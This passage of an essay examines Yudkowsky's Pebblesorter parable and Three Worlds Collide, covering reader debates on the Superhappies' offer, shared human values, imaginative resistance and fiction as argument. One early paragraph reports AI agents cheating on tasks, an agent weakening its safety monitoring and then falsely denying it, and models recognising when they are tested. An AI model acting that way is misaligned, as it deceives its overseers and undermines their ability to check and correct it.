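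Barnett's argument weakens part of the parable. If the Pebblesorters trained a language model on everything they had ever written about heaps, the model would probably learn the pattern of primes. They could then train other machines on its classifications instead of on a short list of examples that also fits the wrong rule. But they would still need to make a machine pursue the heaps classified as correct, including in situations unlike any in its training. Belrose and Pope have some reason to expect this to go well, since training a model to act on a concept should be easier when the model has already learned it. The parable gives no evidence of how much easier, because none of its characters try this.

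Evidence from 2026 suggests that an AI can know a norm and still often break it. In December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models like these can explain why cheating is wrong, so ignorance is unlikely to account for the difference. ABC News reported in October, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that one agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. The low cheating rates of some models suggest that developers can get a model to follow a norm nearly all the time, as the optimists expect. But according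 to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

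## Whether to accept the Superhappies' offer: how readers divided

Many readers thought Akon was right to accept. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the fan wiki All The Tropes, calls a preference for the Normal Ending one of the most common reactions to the novella. The novella's entry on Tropedia, another fan wiki, says that either ending could count as the happy one, depending on the reader's values, but that Yudkowsky considers the one with billions of deaths good.

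Nobody has polled the readers. The thread under the True Ending has 91 comments, but some people posted repeatedly, and much of the discussion is about fleets, starlines and whether anyone could evacuate a planet in eight hours. Many people also attached conditions to their answers, so they would be hard to sort into two camps.

### Fifteen billion deaths

The simplest argument for accepting is that the alternative is much worse. One reader could have understood blowing up Huygens if the Superhappies had meant to turn humanity into "orgasmium", matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. The same reader would have turned down the actual changes if the Superhappies had offered them as a gift, but would not sacrifice fifteen billion lives to avoid them.

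Someone asked how many humans lived elsewhere, since a small harm to trillions of people might outweigh the deaths of billions. The first reader thought this made no difference, because the total badness of doing the same thing to more and more people might approach a maximum. For example, if each extra victim counted half as much as the one before, the total could never reach twice the harm to the first. But the same discount would apply to the deaths at Huygens, so the argument works only if the maximum for killing people is higher than the maximum for altering them.

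Another reader pointed out that accepting would kill people too. A quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves in the Normal Ending. If the rest of humanity did so at the same rate, the suicides would outnumber the population of Huygens if there were more than sixty billion humans. The story never gives the total human population. But a research ship's crew is a poor sample of a species, and the suicides come from horror at the change, which most of the readers who favored accepting didn't share.

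Several of these readers were not much bothered by the idea of eating infants. One had no objection to human meat as long as nobody killed a conscious being to get it, and was curious to taste meat grown from their own cells. Another would accept the offer only if the infants had never been conscious, and otherwise advised people to "blow up Huygens twice as hard".

Some readers who favored accepting the offer also doubted that destroying Huygens would keep the Superhappies away for long, because such a fast-growing species would probably find another route to humanity. Yudkowsky replied that another meeting was exceedingly unlikely because the starlines have nothing to do with ordinary distances. Other readers who favored accepting wanted the Superhappies as allies, in case the next aliens were equally powerful and less friendly.

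### Attachment to pain

One reader who favored accepting the offer thought the wish to stay human came at least partly from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way. The reader argued that people don't stay the same for long anyway, since a five-year-old is very different from the same person at twenty-five.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this bias. Anyone who thinks it would be bad either to reduce something or to increase it should be able to explain why the present amount is best. Few people who would refuse the Superhappies' offer would want children to feel more pain than they do now, so most of them should be able to explain why evolution, which doesn't select for well-being, produced the right amount.

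The humans in the novella have already legalised non-consensual sex, and one reader was not sure that losing romantic troubles would be a much bigger change.

Some people want humanity to abolish suffering on its own, as the Superhappies did. In his slides *The Fate of the Meat World*, which don't mention the novella, the British philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He starts with the gene SCN9A. Some variants of it cause relentless burning pain, others prevent pain entirely, and most people are somewhere in between. Pearce asks prospective parents which variant they would choose for their children, and predicts that the more painful variants will become rare once parents can choose.

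One reader of the novella objected that people who can't feel pain don't notice their injuries. Pearce recognises the problem, and one of his solutions is to replace pain with "information-bearing gradients of pleasure". Someone who touched a hot stove would feel much less wonderful, and would pull their hand away to feel wonderful again. Pearce rejects wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, partly because uniform bliss would be "a recipe for stasis".

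Pearce expects parents to bring about much of this by choice, whereas the Superhappies threaten to send 65,536 ships. But he also suggests reprogramming predators, which can't consent, so that they stop eating other animals alive. One reader of the novella asked why the Superhappies cared about human children but not cats, chimps and dolphins, and thought they should redesign the whole ecology.

Yudkowsky remarked that the Superhappies were so nice that some of his readers had come to agree with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life. He was answering a reader who had asked why the Superhappies would take up part of the Babyeaters' morality even after the Babyeaters had refused to bargain. He said they were being nice, and that this was more or less the whole premise, since they are as nice as aliens can be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values".

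The remark sounds like a warning that people might give up something precious to anyone who asked politely enough. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the readers who agreed were mistaken, because the Superhappies' values could be opposed to Yudkowsky's and still be close to what some humans want.

### What else might go with the pain

Yudkowsky published "Value is Fragile" on 29 January 2009, the day before he began the novella. The post argues that human values have many parts, and that losing even one could make the future worthless. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had all our other values but never got bored might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

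A reader used this post to explain what was wrong with the offer. The Superhappies could not cut out negative feelings and leave the rest of the brain as it was. Without shame and guilt, people would become more antisocial, so the Superhappies would have to remove aggression as well. Every repair would have side effects that needed further repairs. Since nobody knows what a sane human without suffering would be like, the Superhappies would probably use the only model they had, themselves. The resulting people would think like Superhappies, with a few human values added for show.

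The same reader complained that none of this is in the story, so the offer looks better than it should and the people who resist it look trigger-happy. The reader wanted Yudkowsky to add a second part to the Normal Ending that showed the damage.

The refusers' best answer to the charge of status quo bias is that someone can think humans suffer far too much pain and still refuse to let strangers remove it, because the strangers may not understand humans well enough. The Superhappies' first attempt at pornography for humans, for example, included pushing a baby back into its mother, because they had assumed that childbirth was as pleasant for humans as it is for them.

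It is less clear that a painless life would be empty. Wireheading looks pathetic in rats that press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain and are said to keep pressing until they die. All The Tropes takes the Lord Pilot's last words to mean that he refuses to become a wirehead, but argues that this is the wrong objection to the Superhappies, who have friends, make things, explore, and came to the nova out of curiosity, like everybody else. John Stuart Mill said that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The essay replies that the choice here is between Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied.

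That shows that some minds can be both happy and curious, but not that ours can. Another reader found support for caution in the Lady 3rd's own statement that her people still feel pain for others because they preferred to keep a simple, general ability to feel what others feel. They didn't want to meddle with something they value, and Akon could have given her the same reason for keeping human pain.

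### An order, and perhaps the first of many

Some readers would have objected even if the alteration were perfectly safe. One wrote that the plan was "not a compromise, but an order", since beings that powerful could get agreement to anything. Another compared Akon to Columbus being asked to speak for all of Eurasia, and argued that although many individuals might want the changes, Akon could not consent for the rest.

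Readers disagreed about whether changing someone in this way amounts to killing them. One man said that if a procedure turned him into a completely different person, he would call it murder even if it left him healthy. Another reader asked whether he would also call it a birth. A third agreed that a big enough change to a mind kills the person, but pointed out that the humans could reform the Babyeaters without killing anyone, by altering only young that were not yet sentient. The Superhappies want to change people who are already alive, so this defence doesn't apply to their offer.

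One reader argued that if humanity compromises with every species it meets, everyone's values will eventually lose whatever made them distinctive. Suppose three species merge on equal terms, and the merged civilisation then gives half the say to each new species it meets. After ten more meetings, human values would have 1/3,072 of the say. Values don't combine this neatly, and some compromises might require giving up very little, but the Superhappies should be worried too. A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, Peter Watts's review of the novella, asked how long they could keep blending with others before they were no longer super happy.

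Another reader joked that the crew should exploit the procedure by going back and blowing up Earth's own star, which would break humanity into many isolated groups. The Superhappies would hunt them down one at a time and make a fair compromise with each, and every compromise would make the final mixture more human. This is a real flaw in the procedure, because if each civilisation gets an equal say regardless of its size, any civilisation can gain influence by splitting up.

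### Readers who rejected the choice

The Superhappies call their plan a compromise, but the Babyeaters rejected it and were killed for refusing. Several readers thought this alone made it unfair. One asked how the Superhappies could consider what they offered in return adequate when the Babyeaters had refused it, and said they should have kept offering more until the Babyeaters were willing to accept. Another suggested imagining the roles reversed, with powerful Babyeaters making a one-sided proposal to a primitive Superhappy ship and destroying it when the crew refused.

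The Babyeaters also seem to get little of value from the exchange. Humans and Superhappies would eat infants that had never been conscious, but Babyeater parents admire the sacrifice because it hurts. One reader thought Superhappy art and jokes were worth almost nothing to the other two species. Another wanted to drop the exchange of values, since humans don't need the Superhappies to acquire a sense of humour. Humanity could then ask for smaller changes to itself, such as losing only bodily pain and the worst depression.

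A bargain that the Babyeaters would accept, however, would probably let them go on eating conscious children. One commenter asked whether the people who preferred the Babyeaters to the Superhappies had forgotten how much suffering this involved. Each adult accounts for about ten eaten children a year, and each child takes about a month to die, so at any moment there are about 0.83 dying children for every adult. Dying children therefore make up about 45 per cent of the combined number of adults and dying children.

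When LessWrong readers reread the novella in 2013, one was disappointed by Akon's bargaining. The reader said Akon should have begun by asking for the Superhappies' ability to share feelings, so that humans could feel their children's pain before deciding anything, and should have warned the Superhappies that many people would kill themselves. Another reader replied that the Superhappies consider feeling others' pain a flaw in their own design, so they were unlikely to begin by spreading it to more people.

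Other readers wanted to leave the decision to individuals. One suggested that the Superhappies turn off everyone's pain but let people turn it back on, which would spare children who had not chosen to suffer. This would address the Lady 3rd's complaint about the children, but it might not satisfy her people, who would still share the pain of anyone who turned it on. Another reader would have let the Superhappies invite human infants to leave their parents and join them, and expected every infant to accept. Someone objected that a baby a few months old has no mind capable of agreeing to anything.

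### Leaving the neighbours alone

A reader on TV Tropes asked why none of the three species suggests the obvious solution of leaving one another alone, with Babyeaters eating babies, Superhappies feeling no pain, and humans feeling some. One reply was that each species finds the others too evil to tolerate. Another was that a species that believed in leaving others alone would probably avoid contact with these three or destroy any route to its own worlds.

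An unusual argument for leaving the Babyeaters alone treats the children as free riders. A child who escaped would grow up to support the custom, so it wants the benefits of the system without bearing its share of the burden, like a thief who supports prison for everyone else. The reply was that humans don't want any Babyeater to eat children, so they would save the child now and stop it eating its own young later. Under the free-rider argument, the child must also accept the risk of being eaten in return for a benefit it will almost certainly not live to enjoy.

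The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, gives a more careful account of when to interfere. He imagines honest, law-abiding people whose great passion is making paperclips. He argues that even someone who thinks this wastes metal should let them do it in their own backyards, but that nobody has the right to torture a child there. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky had the humans meet a species that eats conscious, suffering children rather than one that harmlessly makes paperclips. He also credits Yudkowsky for having the crew look for ways to save the children while preserving the culture.

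The Superhappies can appeal to the same exception, since they say they are helping human children. They have a fair case on bodily pain. If a father refused his daughter an anaesthetic during surgery because he thought pain builds character, most liberal societies would overrule him. It would be much harder to justify invading a planet to spare its teenagers embarrassment or its adults unrequited love.

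In a comment on the essay, tailcalled suggested that humans and Babyeaters could avoid war if each kept to its own domain. Humans would still care about child abuse, but only of human children. Tailcalled conceded that the story's setup rules this out. The arrangement would also require the Lord Pilot to hear the children screaming and decide that it was none of his business.

Some readers thought he should do just that, or at least not start a war. One asked how we would want a stronger species with different values to treat us, and concluded that humans should not attack the Babyeaters. The reader added that countries rarely go to war to stop atrocities elsewhere, such as female circumcision, and have good reasons not to. In a later discussion, someone predicted that real humans would express extreme indignation about the Babyeaters but do nothing. Another participant thought this far too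 cynical, given how often people have fought over religion and politics.

Akon noticed that the Superhappies offered humanity more than his officers had planned to offer the Babyeaters. If we should treat the weak as we hope the strong will treat us, humanity could hardly complain about the Superhappies' offer.

Peter Watts wrote his review before the endings appeared, so he gave no verdict on the offer, but he did discuss the aliens with his readers. One of them said that the Superhappies overreacted to mild suffering. Watts distrusted words like "mild" and "extreme" because they depend on what someone is used to. Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for a starving man and a hardship for Bill Gates. Watts thought it dangerous to treat one's own baseline as universal. The reader replied that we can still compare suffering, but should do so by each creature's own experience of it, including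 the Babyeater children's. By that test, the Superhappies would first have to find out what embarrassment is like for a human, and they might learn that most people would rather keep it than have strangers rewrite their minds.

### The hedonium shockwave

The argument resumed in May 2026, when the writer ozymandias posted a very short story, *What I did in the hedonium shockwave*, on LessWrong. Hedonium is imaginary matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. In the story, a wave that turns everything into hedonium is ten days from Earth. The narrator, Emma, is six and a half and is looking forward to it. She expects to have sweets for dinner, get a mermaid toy and become a princess who trains Pokémon, and she doesn't understand why the adults keep crying.

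Two commenters compared it with Yudkowsky's aliens. One called it a very nice follow-up. The other said the Superhappies would turn each person into a happier person, whereas the shockwave would probably take people apart and use their atoms for something else that was happy, so Emma would not be there to enjoy it.

Some readers liked the shockwave anyway. One said that Western culture places unusual value on personal identity and that many Buddhists regard its loss as the highest good. Another argued that the adults' fear proves nothing, since people want to stay human only because evolution gave them that wish. But the same could be said of the wish to be happy, so the argument is no reason to prefer hedonium to paperclips.

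The sharpest disagreement was about force. One reader thought a universe of hedonium would be better than one full of people having specific wonderful experiences, but that it would still be wrong to convert anyone who objected, because people have rights over themselves and their property. A second reader replied that nature had already programmed us, without our consent, to cling to life and have children, so a hedonium shockwave would not violate any free choice and the only choice was between two kinds of forced programming. But even if nobody chooses their first desires, it still matters to people whether someone overrides the desires they have.

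### Do humans share one set of values?

The novella's readers were a favourable test of Yudkowsky's presumption that humans share a moral standard, because they followed the same blog, many had read his posts on metaethics, and all were judging the same few pages. One reader was struck that such a similar group could have completely different intuitions about which ending was better, and concluded that real aliens might be far stranger than Yudkowsky's.

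Much of the disagreement, though, was about facts. The readers differed over whether removing pain would damage the rest of the mind, whether the Superhappies would find another way to Earth, and how many people would kill themselves. Someone who would accept if the changes had no hidden side effects may have exactly the same values as someone who refuses because they are sure there would be some. Others seem to care about the same things but weigh them differently. The reader who would have refused the changes as a gift, but would accept them to save fifteen billion lives, had some sympathy with both sides.

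To find a difference in values, we have to settle the facts and see who still disagrees. One exchange about the hedonium shockwave came close to doing this. A reader had welcomed the shockwave, assuming people would survive it. When another commenter explained that they probably wouldn't, the reader found the story more bittersweet and understood why the adults were upset, but would still have been "overall quite happy" about the shockwave because there is so much intense suffering on Earth. The reader added that nobody should actually start one, since nobody could be sure it would work. So the two may agree about what to do now but disagree about which future would be best.

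A single exchange can't show that the difference would survive unlimited reflection, and Yudkowsky could say that one of the two has misapplied a standard they share. If humans don't all share a standard, his theory implies that some of the people arguing about the offer meant different things by "right". Carlsmith describes a related tendency among people who worry about AI. After deciding that they can't trust a machine to reshape the universe according to its own values, they find reasons to distrust more and more humans as well.

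One reader of the True Ending came away from the comments appreciating the Superhappies' values more than those of some other readers, and supposed that Yudkowsky's aliens were not so alien after all.

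## Where the stories mislead

Yudkowsky's stories are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "intuition pumps", thought experiments built to draw out a particular intuition. Dennett coined the term in 1980 as an insult to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Most people feel that the man doesn't understand the messages, and Searle inferred that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett later said that he loved intuition pumps and counted Plato's cave among the great ones. But in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996) he said, "They're not arguments, they're stories," and warned that people can misuse them.

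Dennett got his method for checking thought experiments from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a LessWrong essay, Hofstadter's advice was to treat the story as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs". For the Chinese Room, the two men varied the system's material, size, speed and accuracy, as well as the kind of being inside, and argued that different settings produced different intuitions. A simplification is harmless if it only removes irrelevant complications, but we should distrust the conclusion if the simplification is what produces the intuition.

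### A tidier morality than ours

The Pebblesorters' hidden rule can be stated in one line of mathematics. One reader found it odd that beings with computers had never noticed it, and another pointed out that readers would have missed the rule too if it had been much harder. Because we know the rule, we can see that Biko was wrong and that his descendants improved on him. The story can therefore tempt us to conclude that moral disputes have answers of the same kind.

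Suppose the Pebblesorters also cared, without knowing it, about whether a heap stacks into a square pyramid. Biko's heap does, since 91 = 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1. No pyramid of more than 5 pebbles is prime, so every larger pyramid would satisfy one concern and violate the other. Shouting "13!" would still prove that 91 isn't prime, but Biko's admirers could agree and keep the heap for its shape. Whether the heap was correct overall would depend on how much the Pebblesorters cared about each property, and even their brains might not contain an exact answer.

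Human morality looks more like this version. People care about promises, pain, fairness and loyalty, and many of their hardest arguments are about which of these should give way. Yudkowsky agrees that human values have many parts. The parable still supports his claim that people can be wrong about their own standard, but its use of prime numbers can lead readers to expect one good proof to end a moral dispute.

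Every Pebblesorter also follows the same rule. Suppose instead that Y'ha-nthlei approves of primes, while Y'not'ha-nthlei approves of a heap of *n* pebbles whenever *n* is greater than 1 and divides 2ⁿ − 2. A heap of 7 passes the second test, because 2⁷ − 2 = 126 = 7 × 18, and a heap of 9 fails. Every prime passes, and so do some other numbers, the smallest of which is 341 = 11 × 31. The two countries would agree about every heap of up to 340 pebbles, and about all but seven of the sizes up to 2,000. Both countries would reject 91 and 1957. But if someone in Y'not'ha-nthlei built a heap of 341 and a visitor set a heap of 11 beside a heap of 31, the builders would be unmoved, and each country would probably think the other was bad at arithmetic.

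Humans could be in this position without knowing it. Nearly everyone condemns killing people for fun, which is some evidence that we share a standard, but people with different standards could easily agree about that and disagree about how to treat pigs.

We also see the Pebblesorters from outside. Their question looks objective because we know the answer, and their lives look absurd because we don't care about it. Nobody is in that position with human morality. A Pebblesorter could write an equally dry story about a species that exchanges metal rings and weeps when one goes missing, and few human readers would conclude that marriage is pointless. Much of the pebble comparison's force comes from this dry narration. If Yudkowsky had told the story from the viewpoint of someone who loved Biko's gemstones and had to scatter them, heaps might seem less silly, but readers would have learned nothing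 new about whether heaps matter.

Finally, an incorrect heap hurts nobody. Until the war, the story is rather funny, and a reader may conclude that beings with different values should leave each other alone. But suppose the elders sorted children instead of pebbles. If a village had 24, an incorrect number, they would leave one on a hillside to die. The rule would be the same, and Yudkowsky could still say that the elders are talking about primes and not about right and wrong, but hardly anyone would be content to leave them alone.

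Human morality also has a source of evidence that pebble sorting lacks, because people who suffer under a moral rule can describe what it does to them. A slaveholder who listened to a slave could learn something he would never have found by examining his own intuitions. Pebbles don't experience being in a heap of 91, so the sorters can consult only their feelings and their arithmetic.

### A perfect translator and a short deadline

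Yudkowsky put victims at the centre of the novella, so it isn't harmless like the parable, but it has its own simplifications, including the translation. The program attached only 70 per cent confidence to the first greeting, yet a day later the crew have no serious doubt that the children are conscious, that being eaten is agony, that the adults know this and that the adults could stop if they wanted to. If each of these four claims independently had only a 70 per cent chance of being true, all four would be true about 24 per cent of the time, and the Lord Pilot's crusade would be reckless. We would still feel horror at the cull, because we are reacting to what the crew believe is happening, but we should no longer be ready to act on it.

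Each species also acts as a united group. Akon speaks for all humans, the Lady 3rd speaks for all Superhappies, and no adult Babyeater campaigns against the cull. One reader mocked this by imagining that Osama bin Laden and the Israeli politician Tzipi Livni had merged the customs of all Arabs and all Jews by private agreement. Cruel human customs usually have local opponents. If one Babyeater in twenty wanted to end the cull, the crew would have Babyeaters to help, and the conflict would no longer be between one species' values and another's.

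The deadline matters even more. In the True Ending, the colonists have less than four hours to get out, and eight would have been enough to save everyone. If they had had another four and a half hours, humanity could have refused the offer and lost a star system, but no lives there. Akon could have kept negotiating the terms if he had had another month. Some readers distrusted a plot that brought two alien species to the same star on the same day. One said that the crew was being tricked by some superior entity, namely Yudkowsky.

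Yudkowsky writes little about what people lose in either ending. He never shows a family on Huygens in its last half hour, or someone who has lived for ten years without pain. Some readers raised this in the comments on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), which he posted a few days after the True Ending. One thought he had made the best possible case for the Superhappies' argument but not for their ending. The ending in which humanity accepts their offer gets one rather dull chapter, where everybody finds the future horrible, while the ending in which it refuses gets two, with clever use of the prediction markets and revelations about the characters. Another reader asked why escaping alteration was worth fifteen billion lives but not worth destroying Earth and breaking up the colonies, and found no argument in the story for drawing the line there. An extra chapter about an altered family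 could sway readers either way, depending on whether the parents still seemed to love their children.

The human society's law on non-consensual sex is another complication, because it affects whom readers side with even though it does nothing for the plot. Readers who find the law as alien as anything the Superhappies propose may not see why this humanity is worth such a sacrifice. If the crew had lived under laws like ours, more readers would probably have supported refusing the Superhappies' proposal.

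### Vassar's objection

Humans in the novella want to reform the Babyeaters, and Superhappies want to reform humans. Michael Vassar, who commented while the novella was still appearing, rejected the comparison between the two cases, which naturally suggests that we look to the Superhappies as the Babyeaters look to us and should therefore be humbler about our own values. He thought it failed because Superhappy values attract humans, and may even seem a better expression of human values than human life is, but human values do not attract the Babyeaters. So humans do not face the kind of threat to their values that the Babyeaters do.

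Another reader replied that the Babyeaters presumably dislike suffering too. They would prevent it outside the cull but think sparing the young would be far worse. Humans similarly dislike pain but may think losing the right to run their own lives would be worse. Both species therefore have a value that supports the change and a stronger one that opposes it.

To decide between them, it helps to take the proposed changes one at a time:

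| Proposed change | Who wants it | Does it appeal to those who would change? |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters stop eating conscious children | Humans and Superhappies | Slightly. The parents love their children, but they see that love as something to overcome. |
| Humans lose bodily pain | Superhappies | Yes. Humans invented anaesthetics for themselves. |
| Humans lose embarrassment and romantic troubles | Superhappies | To some people, and probably not all the time. |
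| Humans eat infants that are not yet sentient | Superhappies, as a concession to the Babyeaters | Hardly at all. |

Vassar is right about pain, the part of the offer that readers found most attractive. His objection is weaker for embarrassment and fails for the infants. It also doesn't apply to the use of force, which few people welcome even when the result is pleasant.

A fairer test would replace the Superhappies with Pebblesorters who have 65,536 ships. They offer to alter us to love prime heaps, and in return they will learn to enjoy our music. Humans would see nothing good in this offer, and anyone who accepted it would do so out of fear. That is closer to what the Babyeaters faced. Readers who warm to the Superhappies' offer are mostly responding to something humans already wanted, so their reaction is poor evidence of how anyone would respond to truly foreign values.

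### Why the Babyeaters are easy to read about

Readers of the novella accept its starlines and crystal brains, but as David Hume noticed in 1757, we are much less willing to accept a story's morality. He could enjoy an old poem in which princesses fetch water, but not one that describes vicious conduct without disapproving of it. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. Philosophers now call this imaginative resistance. In the standard example, which Kendall Walton gave in 1994, a story states that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, Tamar Gendler observed that such a sentence suddenly makes us aware of a narrator, and we want to answer, "That's what you think".

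Philosophers disagree about whether readers are unable or unwilling to accept a story's claim that a wrongful killing was right. Walton suspects that they are unable. A story in which a ship outruns light contradicts only physics, which readers can set aside while reading. But whether a killing is right depends on the other facts about it, and once the story has supplied them, readers may be unable to imagine those facts supporting a different verdict.

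Gendler thought that readers are unwilling to accept the story's moral verdict because they suspect the author wants them to apply it to real babies. She argued that impossibility can't be the obstacle, since we can follow stories about impossible things, and she wrote one in which 12 both is and isn't the sum of 5 and 7. By the same reasoning, readers could probably follow a parable in which 91 is prime.

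Others think the trouble is a lack of context. Kathleen Stock suggests that we might accept the sentence about Giselda if girls in her town faced unspeakable slavery. The Babyeaters once had such a context, because their ancestors could not feed all their young. Yudkowsky removed it by giving them the technology to bear one child at a time.

Experiments confirm that people outside academic philosophy experience imaginative resistance, though it varies. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, found that it depends partly on genre. In a study that OnFiction (2014) describes, people who knew Greek myths well had less trouble imagining the morality of one. When asked whether they experience the resistance, some people say they can imagine anything and others don't even want to think about the example, according to *Empirically Investigating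 Imaginative Resistance*.

*Emotion in imaginative resistance* (2021) contains the most relevant result for the novella. In the first of its three studies, 176 participants resisted the idea that harmful acts could be morally acceptable in a story's world, whatever the author claimed. But they did not resist the idea that the person who did the harm *believed* it was acceptable. A second study, with 167 participants, produced the same pattern.

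Yudkowsky reports that the Babyeaters call eating their children good, but he never says in his own voice that it is good. Readers therefore only have to imagine beings who approve of eating children, which is easier than imagining a world in which eating children is right. Relativists can't use the ease of reading the story as evidence that such a world is possible.

If the narrator stated in the opening chapter that the children died in agony and that this was right, because they were children, most readers would resist the claim. Yudkowsky's theory predicts this, since on his view "right" keeps its usual meaning even in a story about aliens. But a relativist can say that readers are applying their own standard, and Gendler can say that they distrust the author. The resistance therefore doesn't establish Yudkowsky's theory.

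### A warning and a defence

In 2007, before he wrote either story, Yudkowsky warned against learning about the world from fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people who heard him mention advanced AI immediately brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but they treated the events in them like historical cases from some other planet.

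Yudkowsky gave several reasons why even a careful story is not a forecast. An author can't write "I don't know" and has to choose one future. His example was that a hero can't carry a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar. Stories also influence which questions people ask. Journalists wanted to know whether the future would be like one film or another, and he thought that whoever controls the terms of a debate very nearly controls its outcome. The two endings of his own novella have the same effect, since readers busy choosing between them may not ask whether they would ever face such a choice.

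Detail makes the stories more misleading. Rationally Speaking's *Truth from Fiction* (2010) describes a Cold War experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People thought the Soviet Union was more likely to invade Poland and the United States then withdraw its ambassador than the United States was to withdraw its ambassador for any reason. The first can't be more likely, because it is one way for the second to happen. The Babyeaters' long evolutionary history may likewise make them seem more probable, even though each added detail is another thing that would have to be true.

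*(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* opens with a reader's comment, first posted under the novella's fifth chapter before either ending had appeared. The reader felt themselves agreeing with Yudkowsky more than before, and wrote that this "seems to be a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". Robin Hanson similarly worried that, because people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He saw no reason to expect Yudkowsky's choices to lead to better beliefs than any other novelist's, and preferred to read academics who set out their arguments.

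Yudkowsky answered that he had published the explicit arguments first and had worked to make the Superhappies persuasive. Hanson replied that this was no reason for readers to be less wary. Yudkowsky's main defence was that fiction communicates experience, and that doing so can be a valid moral argument. His example was *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the 1852 novel against slavery. He argued that part of what we mean by "wrong" depends on our capacity to feel for others, so a reader who feels the grief of a mother separated from her child has been given a reason to think slavery wrong, and has not merely been swayed. For some people, this might be the only argument that could work.

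He also thought abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction. Anybody can claim that slavery is good for the slave, but it is hard to write a believable story in which it is. Still, he conceded that fiction can bypass a reader's critical faculties and that knowing about the fallacy doesn't eliminate it.

Yvain objected that a novel about a girl in a sweatshop would be just as moving as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, even though the case for and against sweatshops is much more complicated. A novel can make one good point so vividly that readers stop weighing the others. He accepted that the suffering of slaves was a good point against slavery, but he did not consider the novel a valid argument.

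Yudkowsky's two posts conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns beliefs about what will happen and the second concerns how we respond to a situation once we grasp what it is like. But he admits that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* would have deceived its readers if slaves had felt nothing. The novel's force as an argument therefore depends on facts outside it, and there are no such facts about Babyeaters. We can learn from the novella how we would feel if we met them, but not whether we are likely to meet anyone like them or whether an AI would resemble them.

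The reader who felt manipulated had good reason to be suspicious, but agreeing more with Yudkowsky isn't always a sign of manipulation. They could have asked which of his views they now found more convincing, and whether they could defend those views without mentioning the aliens. If he was trying to steer readers, it did not work well, since the first reader to comment on his defence of fiction said the novella had nudged them further towards the Superhappies.

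### When a story need not be plausible

When someone complained that the parable was hard to believe, another reader compared this to complaining about the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. People don't generally reject that example for being unrealistic. The reader also thought the parable would have failed if it had been too believable, because people would have focused on the story and missed the point.

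This is a good defence when the story tests a principle that is supposed to hold in every possible case. If somebody claims that whatever a species sincerely approves of is right, a single Babyeater family is enough to make most people reconsider, however unlikely that family is. The Pebblesorter parable works the same way against the claim that people can't be mistaken about a rule they can't state.

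The defence fails when the conclusion is about what is probable or what we should actually do, or when the unrealistic part of the story produces the intuition. Dennett's rule of thumb was that a thought experiment becomes less useful as it departs further from reality, and he had no patience with philosophers who ask whether a cow could give birth to a shark. He accepted that Galileo had imagined a world without friction, but a physicist can add a little friction and the ball still rolls almost as far. The outcome of the True Ending is more sensitive to its unrealistic details, since fifteen billion people would survive if the story restored four and a half hours.
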